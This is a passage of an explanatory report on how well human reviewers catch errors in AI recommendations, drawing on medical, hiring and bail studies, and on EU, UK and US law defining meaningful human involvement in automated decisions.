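With business software, the AI supplier sees a request and a response but not necessarily what happens next. An employer's program could send Claude the same request whether it then passes the recommendation to a recruiter or straight to the applicant. Automated trading and market operations, which included proposing investments and informing traders, was one of the fastest-growing business uses by February 2026. Some of that work helps people make decisions, even though the software runs by itself.

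### Why self-reported human review is weak evidence

Hospitals, public bodies and financial firms all buy much of their AI, test some of what they buy, and say that staff are in charge of important decisions. That last claim comes almost entirely from the organisations themselves, often from someone who doesn't do the reviewing. A chief information officer may know that a hospital's policy requires a clinician to check each alert without knowing whether clinicians do so on a busy night shift.

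Respondents also disagree about what counts as automated decision-making. In New South Wales, some officials objected when researchers applied the term to software the officials used. They preferred terms such as "workflow system", and some thought that only software that replaced a human decision-maker should count. An official with that view might not report a system whose recommendations staff almost always accept.

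"A person can intervene" is an especially weak form of review. Suppose the employer holds its 8,000 rejection emails in an outbox for 24 hours so that a recruiter can stop any that look wrong. If the recruiter never opens the outbox, the emails go out just as they would in mode B, but the employer could still report that a person was able to intervene in every case.

Organisations may also have reasons to withhold information. Weatherall and colleagues suspected that some agencies didn't report sensitive systems or described them too vaguely to be useful. Only 77 of the 206 state bodies and 35 of the 128 councils they contacted replied, reporting 213 systems in total. According to the International Ombudsman Institute, the Ombudsman's own list had grown to 275 by March 2024, probably because the office kept asking. In the United States, some agencies changed their disclosures because of a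 deadline for making high-impact AI comply with the rules, FedScoop reported.

Even a sincere claim of full review may be unrealistic when AI produces more than people can read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's own staff, found that even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their AI agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Anthropic is an extreme case because it uses far more AI than most organisations, but any organisation will meet the same limit if its AI's output grows faster than the time its staff have to read it.

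Surveys could expose some of these problems by asking how many AI outputs staff reviewed and how many hours they spent reviewing them. If the employer said that recruiters had reviewed all 8,000 recommended rejections in 40 hours, they would have spent an average of 18 seconds on each, including the time to open the application. That wouldn't prove that the recruiters missed anything, but an applicant would learn much more from it than from "a person makes the final decision".

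## How often do human reviewers catch the AI's errors?

In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), the researcher Kyra Wilson cited a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. That review helps applicants only if the reviewer notices the AI's errors.

Reviewers in experiments caught from about a tenth to more than half of wrong outputs. Economists who studied real decisions found that judges and hiring managers often overruled recommendations that were better than their own judgment.

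### Missed errors and bad overrides

A reviewer can fail by accepting a wrong output or by overriding a right one. Researchers measure the first failure with the catch rate, which is how often people make the right final decision after receiving wrong advice. They measure the second with the false override rate, which is how often people depart from right advice.

A catch rate means little without a false override rate. A recruiter who overruled a quarter of the tool's rejections at random would catch 100 of the 400 errors, but would also advance 1,900 of the 7,600 people the tool had correctly screened out.

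Right outputs usually far outnumber wrong ones, so even a few bad overrides per hundred can outweigh the good ones. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate, a reviewer reduces the total number of errors only when

*c* ÷ *f* > (1 − *e*) ÷ *e*

With 5% of rejections wrong, the recruiter must be more than 19 times as likely to overrule a wrong rejection as a correct one to fix more errors than they introduce. A recruiter who catches 25% of the wrong rejections can therefore overrule only 1.3% of the correct ones. If the tool improved so that only 1% of its rejections were wrong, the required ratio would rise to 99.

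This condition treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which they aren't in hiring. An employer who wrongly advances someone may waste an interview, but an applicant who is wrongly rejected may miss out on a job. If a wrong rejection is ten times as bad, the ratio of 19 falls to 1.9.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson et al., 2026) analyses checking tasks with signal detection theory, which measures a person's ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones separately from their willingness to overrule the AI. In the theory's simplest form, ability is *d′* = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*f*), where *c* is the percentage of errors the person catches, *f* is the percentage of correct outputs they overrule, and *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A recruiter who catches 25% of errors and overrules 5% of correct rejections has a *d′* of about 1,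 and so does one who catches 60% and overrules 23%. The second recruiter advances 240 wrongly rejected applicants instead of 100, but also advances about 1,750 correctly rejected applicants instead of 380. If the first recruiter were told to be more suspicious, they could get the second's results without getting any better at telling wrong rejections from right ones.

### The average over hundreds of experiments

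*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g* = −0.23). Adding the AI helped when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone.

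Most of those experiments used older, non-generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI only, using AI agents to find and read the papers. Their October 2026 run covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second estimate is based on only 171 effect sizes, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Results also varied widely between experiments.

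People also gained most from AI when it was better than they were. This is consistent with the 2024 finding because the two comparisons use different baselines. If a person scores 60 alone, the AI scores 80 alone and they score 72 together, the person gains 12 points by using the AI, but the pair scores 8 points lower than the AI alone.

An employer choosing between modes A and B needs to know how a person working with the AI performs compared with the AI alone. When the AI is better than the person, the AI alone does better on average. But this average is a weak guide to any one workplace, because it includes creative tasks as well as decisions and doesn't show whether people missed the AI's errors or overrode its good answers.

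### Doctors given wrong advice

Some of the lowest catch rates come from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the AI, making its first ten suggestions correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

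| Radiologists | Correct readings when the suggestion was right | Correct readings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced readers correctly assessed fewer than half of the mammograms that the AI had labelled wrongly. Inexperienced readers departed from the AI's right suggestions about 20% of the time, and they were no more likely to correct its wrong ones.

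A 2025 trial in Pakistan used a real language model, ChatGPT-4o, and found that errors in the AI's advice did less harm. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes, after a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They could consult the AI's advice or ignore it. The researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases for half of the doctors. Those doctors put the right diagnosis first 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for doctors who received unaltered advice.

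The 76.1% is an average over all six cases, but only three had wrong advice. If the doctors did as well as the comparison group on the other three, they were right in about 62% of the cases with errors (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some of those correct answers may have come from doctors who never saw the error. Doctors who read the wrong advice probably caught it less often than 62% of the time.

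*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI support lowered accuracy below its unaided level, while correct support raised the chance of a right decision about tenfold. Both good and bad advice tend to affect less experienced staff more. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain. An employer that has its newest recruiter check the tool's advice may benefit most when the advice is right but be least protected when it is wrong.

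Heart specialists did much better in a 2026 trial of AMIE, Google's medical language model. The general cardiologists in *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reported that 6.5% of its responses contained clinically significant hallucinations (invented details). Doctors overseeing the model identified most of them, and their assessments had fewer errors overall. Many of the hallucinations were easy to check against the patient's file, such as a scan feature the scan report didn't mention. The cardiologists reported the 6.5% themselves, so it leaves out any errors they overlooked.

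Doctors also fail to use good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 doctors access to GPT-4. Those doctors scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could be due to chance, but the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Some doctors may have dismissed the model's correct answers, and others may have asked it poor questions.

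### Biased recommendations in hiring

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports the University of Washington experiment, in which 528 US adults recruited online screened résumés. Few were likely to be professional recruiters, and the most common answer about hiring experience was "a small amount". Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates, two white men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men, were equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention.

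Participants showed no significant preference for either group when they saw no recommendations or neutral ones. When a simulated AI recommended only one group for a high-status job, such as sales engineer, participants chose mostly from that group about 90% of the time. For low-status jobs, they did so about 85% of the time. When the researchers used a milder bias copied from three real language models, participants' choices closely matched the AI's. In some conditions, even people who called the recommendations poor followed them to a large extent.

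The remaining 10% to 15% can only loosely be called a catch rate. Because the candidates were equally qualified, each choice was defensible by itself, and the bias was visible only across many choices. At work, a recruiter who reads one rejected application may likewise find a plausible reason for the rejection and never learn that the tool rejects similar people of another race less often.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, found a very different result with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The study, done for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, had each professional make 12 choices between two applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a task, such as adding up numbers for five minutes, and the professionals could earn more by choosing people who had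 done it well. Some professionals worked without AI. Others saw recommendations from a random forest, a standard machine-learning model that combines many decision trees. One version of the model used applicants' gender and nationality, and the other did not. The researchers told the professionals which version they had.

The professionals followed even the strongest recommendations only 55% of the time, when tossing a coin would have matched them 50% of the time. They followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one and rated the two as equally fair. The hiring results show how much good advice they wasted:

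| | Discriminatory AI | Fair AI | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sums solved by the applicants they chose | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.1 |
| Average sums if they had always followed the AI | 64.8 | 61.2 | – |

The AI's bias still affected who got the job, despite the low rate of agreement. Professionals who used the discriminatory AI chose Italian applicants less often, and male professionals who had favoured women when deciding alone favoured men instead. The AI's influence didn't improve the professionals' choices.

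Differences in study design probably explain much of the gap between 90% and 55%. The American participants were short of time and had little reason to prefer one qualified candidate to another. The European professionals compared applicants who differed in education, income and interview score, and had strong opinions about which of these mattered. An employer therefore learns little about its own workplace when a vendor quotes an agreement rate from another customer's.

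### Overrides in real workplaces

Experiments rarely show what happens when experienced people overrule a system in their own jobs. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work and let managers hire against its recommendations. An earlier version of the paper, covering 131 locations, found that introducing the test made new workers stay about 15% longer. Among managers with similar applicants, those who more often overruled the test hired workers who left sooner.

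The result suggests that managers often overruled the test because of bias or poor judgment. If they had mostly done so because they knew something useful about an applicant, more overrides should have led to better hires. Managers care about more than length of stay, though, and some may have knowingly hired a very good worker who was likely to leave.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges in a US city who decided whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm predicted each defendant's risk, and the judge could overrule it. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers developed statistical methods to estimate this and compare the judges with the algorithm. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most judges' overrides were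 no better than random.

The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They appeared to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less to highly salient events. An employer could look for such recruiters by tracking the later performance of candidates they accepted after the algorithm had rejected them, but it would need many overrides per recruiter to tell skill from luck.

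### Why reviewers miss errors

People find it hard to stay alert for rare errors. At three minutes per application, the employer's recruiter would see one wrong rejection an hour. But the radiologists saw wrong suggestions in 30% of their later cases, and the Pakistani doctors in half of theirs. MedPath's copy of the Pakistani trial's registration lists diminished vigilance, fatigue and time pressure among the factors that can worsen automation bias, though the trial wasn't designed to measure each one separately. If vigilance falls as errors become rarer, laboratory catch rates overstate how often reviewers would catch the errors of a tool that is right 95% of the time.

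More time may help reviewers catch errors, but it isn't enough. In the study by Wilson and colleagues, people had about a minute per qualified résumé, to match real screening, and they copied the AI. The doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case and were still less accurate when the advice was wrong. Time is useful only if the reviewer has something to check the output against. People defer more when an output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

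Reviewers with independent information can check the AI's output. The best judges seem to have had some, while the European professionals saw the same facts as the AI. In the hiring example, the CV of the applicant with the three-year career break may also list 12 years of relevant work. A recruiter can see that the tool was wrong by reading the CV, but not from "experience: low" and a score of 31 alone.

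Reviewers may also risk more blame when they depart from a recommendation. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they didn't. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. One explanation is that a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice can share the blame if the person commits a crime. A recruiter has a similar incentive to follow a screening tool, because a bad hire made against its recommendation is seen as the recruiter's mistake, while hardly anyone hears about a good applicant the tool rejected.

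Closer scrutiny can strengthen this incentive. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed. Employers also exert pressure. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals in the European study, participants generally put their employer's perspective ahead of challenging its norms, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

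### Do these results apply to current models?

Only some of the studies used generative AI, and none of the main experiments used a model from late 2026.

| Study | AI used | What probably carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | Simulated suggestions | The tendency to defer, but perhaps not the exact rates |
| Diagnosis in Pakistan | ChatGPT-4o with inserted errors | The harm from plausible errors |
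| Wilson and colleagues | Simulated, partly copied from real models | The difficulty of noticing a biased pattern |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Random forest with explanations | The difficulty of telling when to disagree |
| Angelova and colleagues | Algorithm predicting defendants' risk | The low quality of most overrides |
| Hoffman and colleagues | Job test | The cost of frequent overrides |

AI makes fewer errors now than when these studies were done, so reviewers, whose attention hasn't improved, have to tell errors from correct output more accurately to be of any use. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. Peh and colleagues ran about 700 simulated attempts at workplace test tasks and found that a current model, working alone, could overcome many of the usual ways of making a task hard. A recruiter checking such a model's work may find few obvious mistakes.

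Fluent writing may make errors harder for reviewers to catch, because a language model can give a confident-sounding reason for a wrong rejection where an older tool gave only a score. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Ignoring good advice also does more harm when the AI is stronger, so the field results on overrides may understate the problem for current tools.

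### Remedies and how far they work

Warnings from other AI models have the best direct evidence of helping reviewers catch errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 doctors trained in AI use evaluated six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of them. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a green, amber or red light showing the average rating from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors without these cues, though the true gain could plausibly be 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The warnings will also fail whenever the other models make the same mistake.

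The evidence that training and explanations help reviewers catch errors is weaker. The doctors in Pakistan still followed wrong advice after a 20-hour course, but there was no untrained group for comparison, so it is unknown how much the course helped. Peh and colleagues point out that people who know models fabricate information may still miss a fabrication in their own work under time pressure. Wilson and colleagues gave some participants a test of unconscious racial associations before the screening task. Choices that went against stereotypes rose by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Explanations were associated with larger gains in *AutoAnalysis*, but the European professionals saw a grade for every trait and still chose little better than chance.

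Reviewers can also decide before they see the AI's output. They then have their own opinion to compare with the AI's, but they must spend the full time on every case and may still abandon a right answer when the AI disagrees. Gaudeul and colleagues tried a partial version, asking professionals which traits they valued before showing them any recommendation. Every group answered these questions, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the questions reduced automation bias. The professionals' choices were still poor, which suggests that committing to an opinion first helps only when the opinion is good.

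An employer can measure its own catch rate by planting errors. Suppose it takes 50 applications that experienced recruiters agree should advance, labels them "reject" and mixes them in with the tool's real recommendations. If the recruiter reviewing them advances 20, the catch rate is 40%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The employer would also have to plant correct rejections to measure how often the recruiter wrongly overrides the tool. The medical trials planted errors to measure performance rather than improve it, so they don't show whether knowing that some errors are planted would make recruiters more alert.

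Selective referral means sending people only the cases where they are most likely to help. The closest evidence is the finding in *AutoAnalysis* that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this link may not be causal. Suppose other models flag 1,000 of the 8,000 rejections as doubtful, and these include 300 of the 400 errors. The recruiter can read them in 50 hours. Because 30% of the flagged rejections are wrong, the ratio needed for overrides to reduce total errors falls from 19 to 2.3. A recruiter who catches 60% of the flagged errors would correct 180 wrong rejections, the same number as one who spends 400 hours reading all 8,000 and catches 45% of the errors. But nobody would review the 100 wrong rejections that no model flagged.

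### What this means for the 400 wrong rejections

The table applies each group's results to the employer's 8,000 recommended rejections. The resulting figures are rough, because diagnosing an illness or choosing between two applicants differs from checking a rejection.

| If the recruiter did as well as | Errors caught, of 400 | Applicants still wrongly rejected | Correct rejections overruled, of 7,600 |
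|---|---|---|---|
| US participants shown severe bias | 37–61 | 339–363 | Unknown |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79 | 321 | About 1,540 |
| European professionals | 180 | 220 | About 3,420 |
| Very experienced radiologists | 182 | 218 | About 1,350 |
| Doctors in Pakistan | 247 | 153 | About 720 |

Even the most successful reviewers would leave 153 people wrongly rejected. In every row with a figure for overruled rejections, the recruiter would also introduce more errors than the tool made alone. Those figures are probably too high for hiring, since many of the 7,600 would be plainly unqualified and an employer with 50 interview places would not let a recruiter advance thousands more people. But a recruiter who overrules fewer rejections because of that limit will also correct fewer of the 400 wrong ones.

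The catch rates also count each error as a separate chance to notice a mistake, but a vendor's tool can repeat one mistake hundreds of times. If it marks down everyone with a career break, a recruiter who spots the pattern can search for career breaks and correct nearly all of those errors in an afternoon, but one who believes that a break means missing experience will agree with the tool every time, however carefully they read the applications.

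## How much must a person do for a decision to count as human in law?

Under EU and UK data protection law, a decision can count as human even if the reviewer misses most of the AI's errors. The test is whether a person had a real part in the decision, which regulators judge mainly by the reviewer's powers, knowledge and working conditions. In the EU, the result can determine whether the employer in the hiring example was allowed to make the decision.

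### Article 22 step by step

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data, and its Article 22 covers automated decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) set out three conditions for the article to apply:

1. There is a decision about a person.
2. The decision is based solely on automated processing. This can include profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their performance at work.
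3. The decision has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The 8,000 automatic rejections in mode B very probably meet all three conditions. Each is a decision, no person takes part, and the applicant loses the chance of a job. The GDPR's preamble gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as one of its two examples of such decisions.

Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the Court read it as a prohibition in principle, so an employer can break it even if no applicant objects. There are three exceptions:

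- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and a controller, the organisation that determines why and how personal data are used.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and provides safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

The employer can't be sure any of these covers its rejections. A recruiter could review all 8,000 in 400 hours, so automation may be convenient rather than necessary. EU regulators accept in their guidelines that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software for the first sift, but this employer has only 10,000. Consent is doubtful because applicants may fear they won't get the job if they refuse.

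The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. If the applicant's CV says the three-year career break was for cancer treatment, a tool that marks them down for the break may be using health data. The employer would then need explicit consent or a law based on substantial public interest.

An employer that relies on the contract or consent exception must let applicants obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. It must also tell them that it uses automated decisions and give "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), the Court ruled in 2025 that this means explaining the procedure and principles actually applied. A company that considers these a trade secret must put that claim to a regulator or court rather than refuse to answer.

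Article 22 doesn't apply if a recruiter takes a meaningful part in the decision before the rejection. If the rejection was automated but lawful, a person has to look at it only when the applicant asks.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells scores predicting, for example, whether a person will repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman the Court calls OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

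The data protection regulator for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed, and the court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision. The CJEU said it could, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

The GDPR doesn't define "decision", the first of the three conditions, but the Court considered the term broad enough to include the result of a credit calculation. The score met the second condition because automated profiling produced it. It met the third, a significant effect on OQ, because the German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

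The Court also argued that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, because it hadn't made an automated decision, and the lender generally couldn't explain it, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by dividing a decision between them.

*To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) notes that this was the first time the Court had interpreted Article 22. The ruling means that a third party's output can be the automated decision even when another company issues the rejection. Regulators and courts have since applied Article 22 to other scoring. Austria's regulator found automated credit scoring indicators unlawful in September 2025, and in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers'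 homes, according to PPC Land (2026).

### What the judgment leaves unclear

The Court set no threshold for "draws strongly". It pointed to the finding that low scores almost always led to refusals, but a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that anyone relied on the score. In the hiring example, 7,600 of the 8,000 recommended rejections are correct, so a recruiter who judged every application perfectly without seeing the tool's output would still agree with 95% of them. A better measure of reliance is how often recruiters would have decided differently without the tool. The employer could estimate this by having them assess a sample of applications before seeing the scores.

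It is also unclear how much difference a careful reviewer at the second company makes. If the score already counts as the decision, a loan officer who studies the file afterwards is arguably too late to make it a human one. But if a bank's officers often depart from the score for good reasons, the bank isn't drawing strongly on it, so the score may not count as the decision.

The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, took the more permissive view in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), its advice to the government on software that selects tax returns and benefit claims for checking. It considered automated selection acceptable if a person then meaningfully assesses the case. But it found that meaningful human intervention was sometimes missing after a selection by the tax authority, the Belastingdienst, or that the authority could not yet show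 that it had taken place.

The judgment fits a credit agency better than many AI vendors. The German court asked about one controller passing a score to another, and SCHUFA calculated its scores by its own methods. The vendor of a screening tool might process applicants' data only on the employer's instructions, which would make the employer the controller for both the score and the rejection. Article 22 would then bind the employer, and the judgment would mainly stop the employer from arguing that the score was just a preparatory step. A vendor that built its own profiles of applicants and sold them to many employers would be much more like SCHUFA.

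Such a vendor's legal position would also depend on how its customers use its scores. The vendor would be making automated decisions for an employer that rejects everyone with a low score, but probably not for one that treats the score as one of ten equal factors. The vendor may not know how each customer uses the score.

The remedies are awkward too. An applicant can demand human intervention from the controller that made the automated decision. If that controller is the credit agency, its staff can correct the score but can't grant the loan, so the applicant may also have to persuade the lender to reconsider the application.

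### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824,990,000 for making fully automated decisions about drivers and not informing them sufficiently. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, summarises the case in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or customer ratings that were too low. It deactivated some accounts permanently when ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber during deactivation.

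The suspected fraud included taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Reuters). Identifying either requires knowing the driver's reasons. A person reviewing the case could have asked whether a road was closed or a passenger had requested a stop, but the Dutch regulator found that nobody reviewed the cases. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator CNIL, which had received the original complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, describes a "complete absence of human intervention".

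Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and excludes suspensions for suspected fraud. ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026) quotes Uber's statement that the case concerned "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". The EDPB confirms that the violations have stopped.

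Neither side had published the full decision when the fine was announced, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. On the regulator's account, the case was easy under Article 22 because Uber had no human reviewer, so there was no review whose adequacy it could defend. The appeal could be harder, because if Uber shows that employees approved the permanent deactivations, the court may have to decide whether their approval was meaningful.

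The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, below the 4% maximum, but Uber may never pay it in full. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far.

### What the Dutch regulator expects of a reviewer

The same regulator has published the most detailed description of a meaningful review. Its draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), came out that March, and a final version followed in July (*Better decision-making with AI*, 2025). The regulator intends the guidance as practical help and cautions in the draft that it isn't a checklist, because what is enough depends on the decision. The criteria below come from the draft.

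Reviewers need the authority to overrule the AI in practice as well as on paper. Employment offices in Poland told staff in a handbook that the system recorded every change they made. Staff feared punishment for mistakes and rarely overruled the algorithm. The draft also describes a manager who has the power to overrule a performance alert and sees at once that it concerns the wrong employee, but can't correct it because nobody has shown them how.

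Competence means knowing how to make the decision and understanding, at least in general terms, how the algorithm reaches its results. The regulator suggests asking whether reviewers could decide without the algorithm and whether they know how often it is wrong. In specialised fields such as medicine, one person may not be able to learn both the subject and the system, so the organisation may need a team.

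Reviewers should also consider all the relevant information, which may include information the AI didn't use. In one example from the draft, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, but the reviewer can see that the worker had a dentist's appointment. How the screen presents information matters too. A risk score in red can make someone seem guilty before the reviewer has read anything, and a score with no explanation gives the reviewer little to assess.

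The draft sets no minimum time per case, because a minor decision may need less time than one that costs someone their income. It treats daily quotas and targets as warning signs. Joining only to check a finished recommendation is generally less meaningful than using the AI's information to reach a decision, although a thorough check can still be enough. The recruiter in mode A is in the weaker position because each application arrives already marked "reject" or "advance".

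Finally, reviewers have to use their power when it is needed. The regulator suggests tracking how often they overrule the AI, giving them some cases without its output, and planting errors to see whether they object. It rightly treats the override rate as only a starting point. Planted errors are better evidence, because reviewers could produce a high override rate by overruling the AI at random, and a low rate may just mean that the tool is good.

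Monitoring reviewers can discourage them from disagreeing, as it did in Poland. The regulator recommends that organisations check the quality of reviewers' work without punishing them for individual mistakes, for this reason.

### The UK allows automated decisions with safeguards

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed its rules on automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took full effect on 5 February 2026 and apply only to decisions made from that date. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

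Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Ministers can make regulations specifying cases that do or don't count as meaningful involvement.

Organisations can now automate most significant decisions, but they must inform the people affected and let them make representations, get human intervention and contest the decision. Tighter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as health data, so the applicant who mentioned cancer treatment might still be able to object to the automation itself.

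Mode B could therefore be lawful in the UK without relying on an exception, as long as the employer provided the safeguards. If a tenth of the 8,000 rejected applicants asked for a person to look again, the recruiter would need 40 hours instead of 400. But if the 400 wrongly rejected applicants were no more likely to ask than the others, only about 40 of them would get a second look.

The Act has a looser test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The employer whose recruiter never opens the 24-hour outbox would probably pass that test but very likely fail the ordinary one, which requires a person to actually be involved.

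The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says human involvement must be active, not a token gesture or "rubber stamp" (ICO). Its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, published in March 2026, covers tools from outside vendors as well as those built in-house. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the draft expects reviewers to have real authority, understand the basis of the output and be able to override it. Another law firm, Edwin Coe, expected the final version later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice.

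According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the draft does not cover systems that only apply rules a person has already set, such as accepting certain types of payment card. Software that rejects every applicant without a required driving licence might therefore be exempt. A cut-off score of 60 is different because a person chose the number but the AI determined who fell below it.

A tool that only ranks candidates is a less obvious case, because it rejects nobody. Edwin Coe nevertheless calls candidate-ranking tools "a textbook example" of automated decision-making. The reasoning in SCHUFA also supports treating the ranking as the decision, since the ranking removes the chances of everyone below the point where the recruiter stops reading.

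The European Commission has proposed moving in the UK's direction. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law published in November 2025, would turn Article 22 into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. PPC Land reports that the text would let an organisation rely on automation even when a person could have made the decision. The employer could then use automation even if 400 hours of reading was a realistic alternative. The change was still a proposal in August 2026, and the existing Article 22 applied to Uber.

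### Three American approaches

California's privacy regulator has written rules on "automated decisionmaking technology". Rijo reports that the state approved them in September 2025 and that the duties apply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, where "substantially replaces" means that the output is used to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

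Colorado's 2024 AI law instead covers AI that makes an important decision, such as one about a job, or is a "substantial factor" in making it. A factor is substantial if an AI system generated it, it assists in the decision and it is capable of altering the outcome. A recommendation can meet that definition even if a recruiter reviews it carefully, so careful review wouldn't exempt the tool. In 2025 legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 to give themselves time to revise it. The 2024 wording is therefore an unreliable guide to an employer's current duties.

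New York City began enforcing its law on automated hiring tools in July 2023. Employers must get an independent bias audit of a covered tool, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including a person's judgment.

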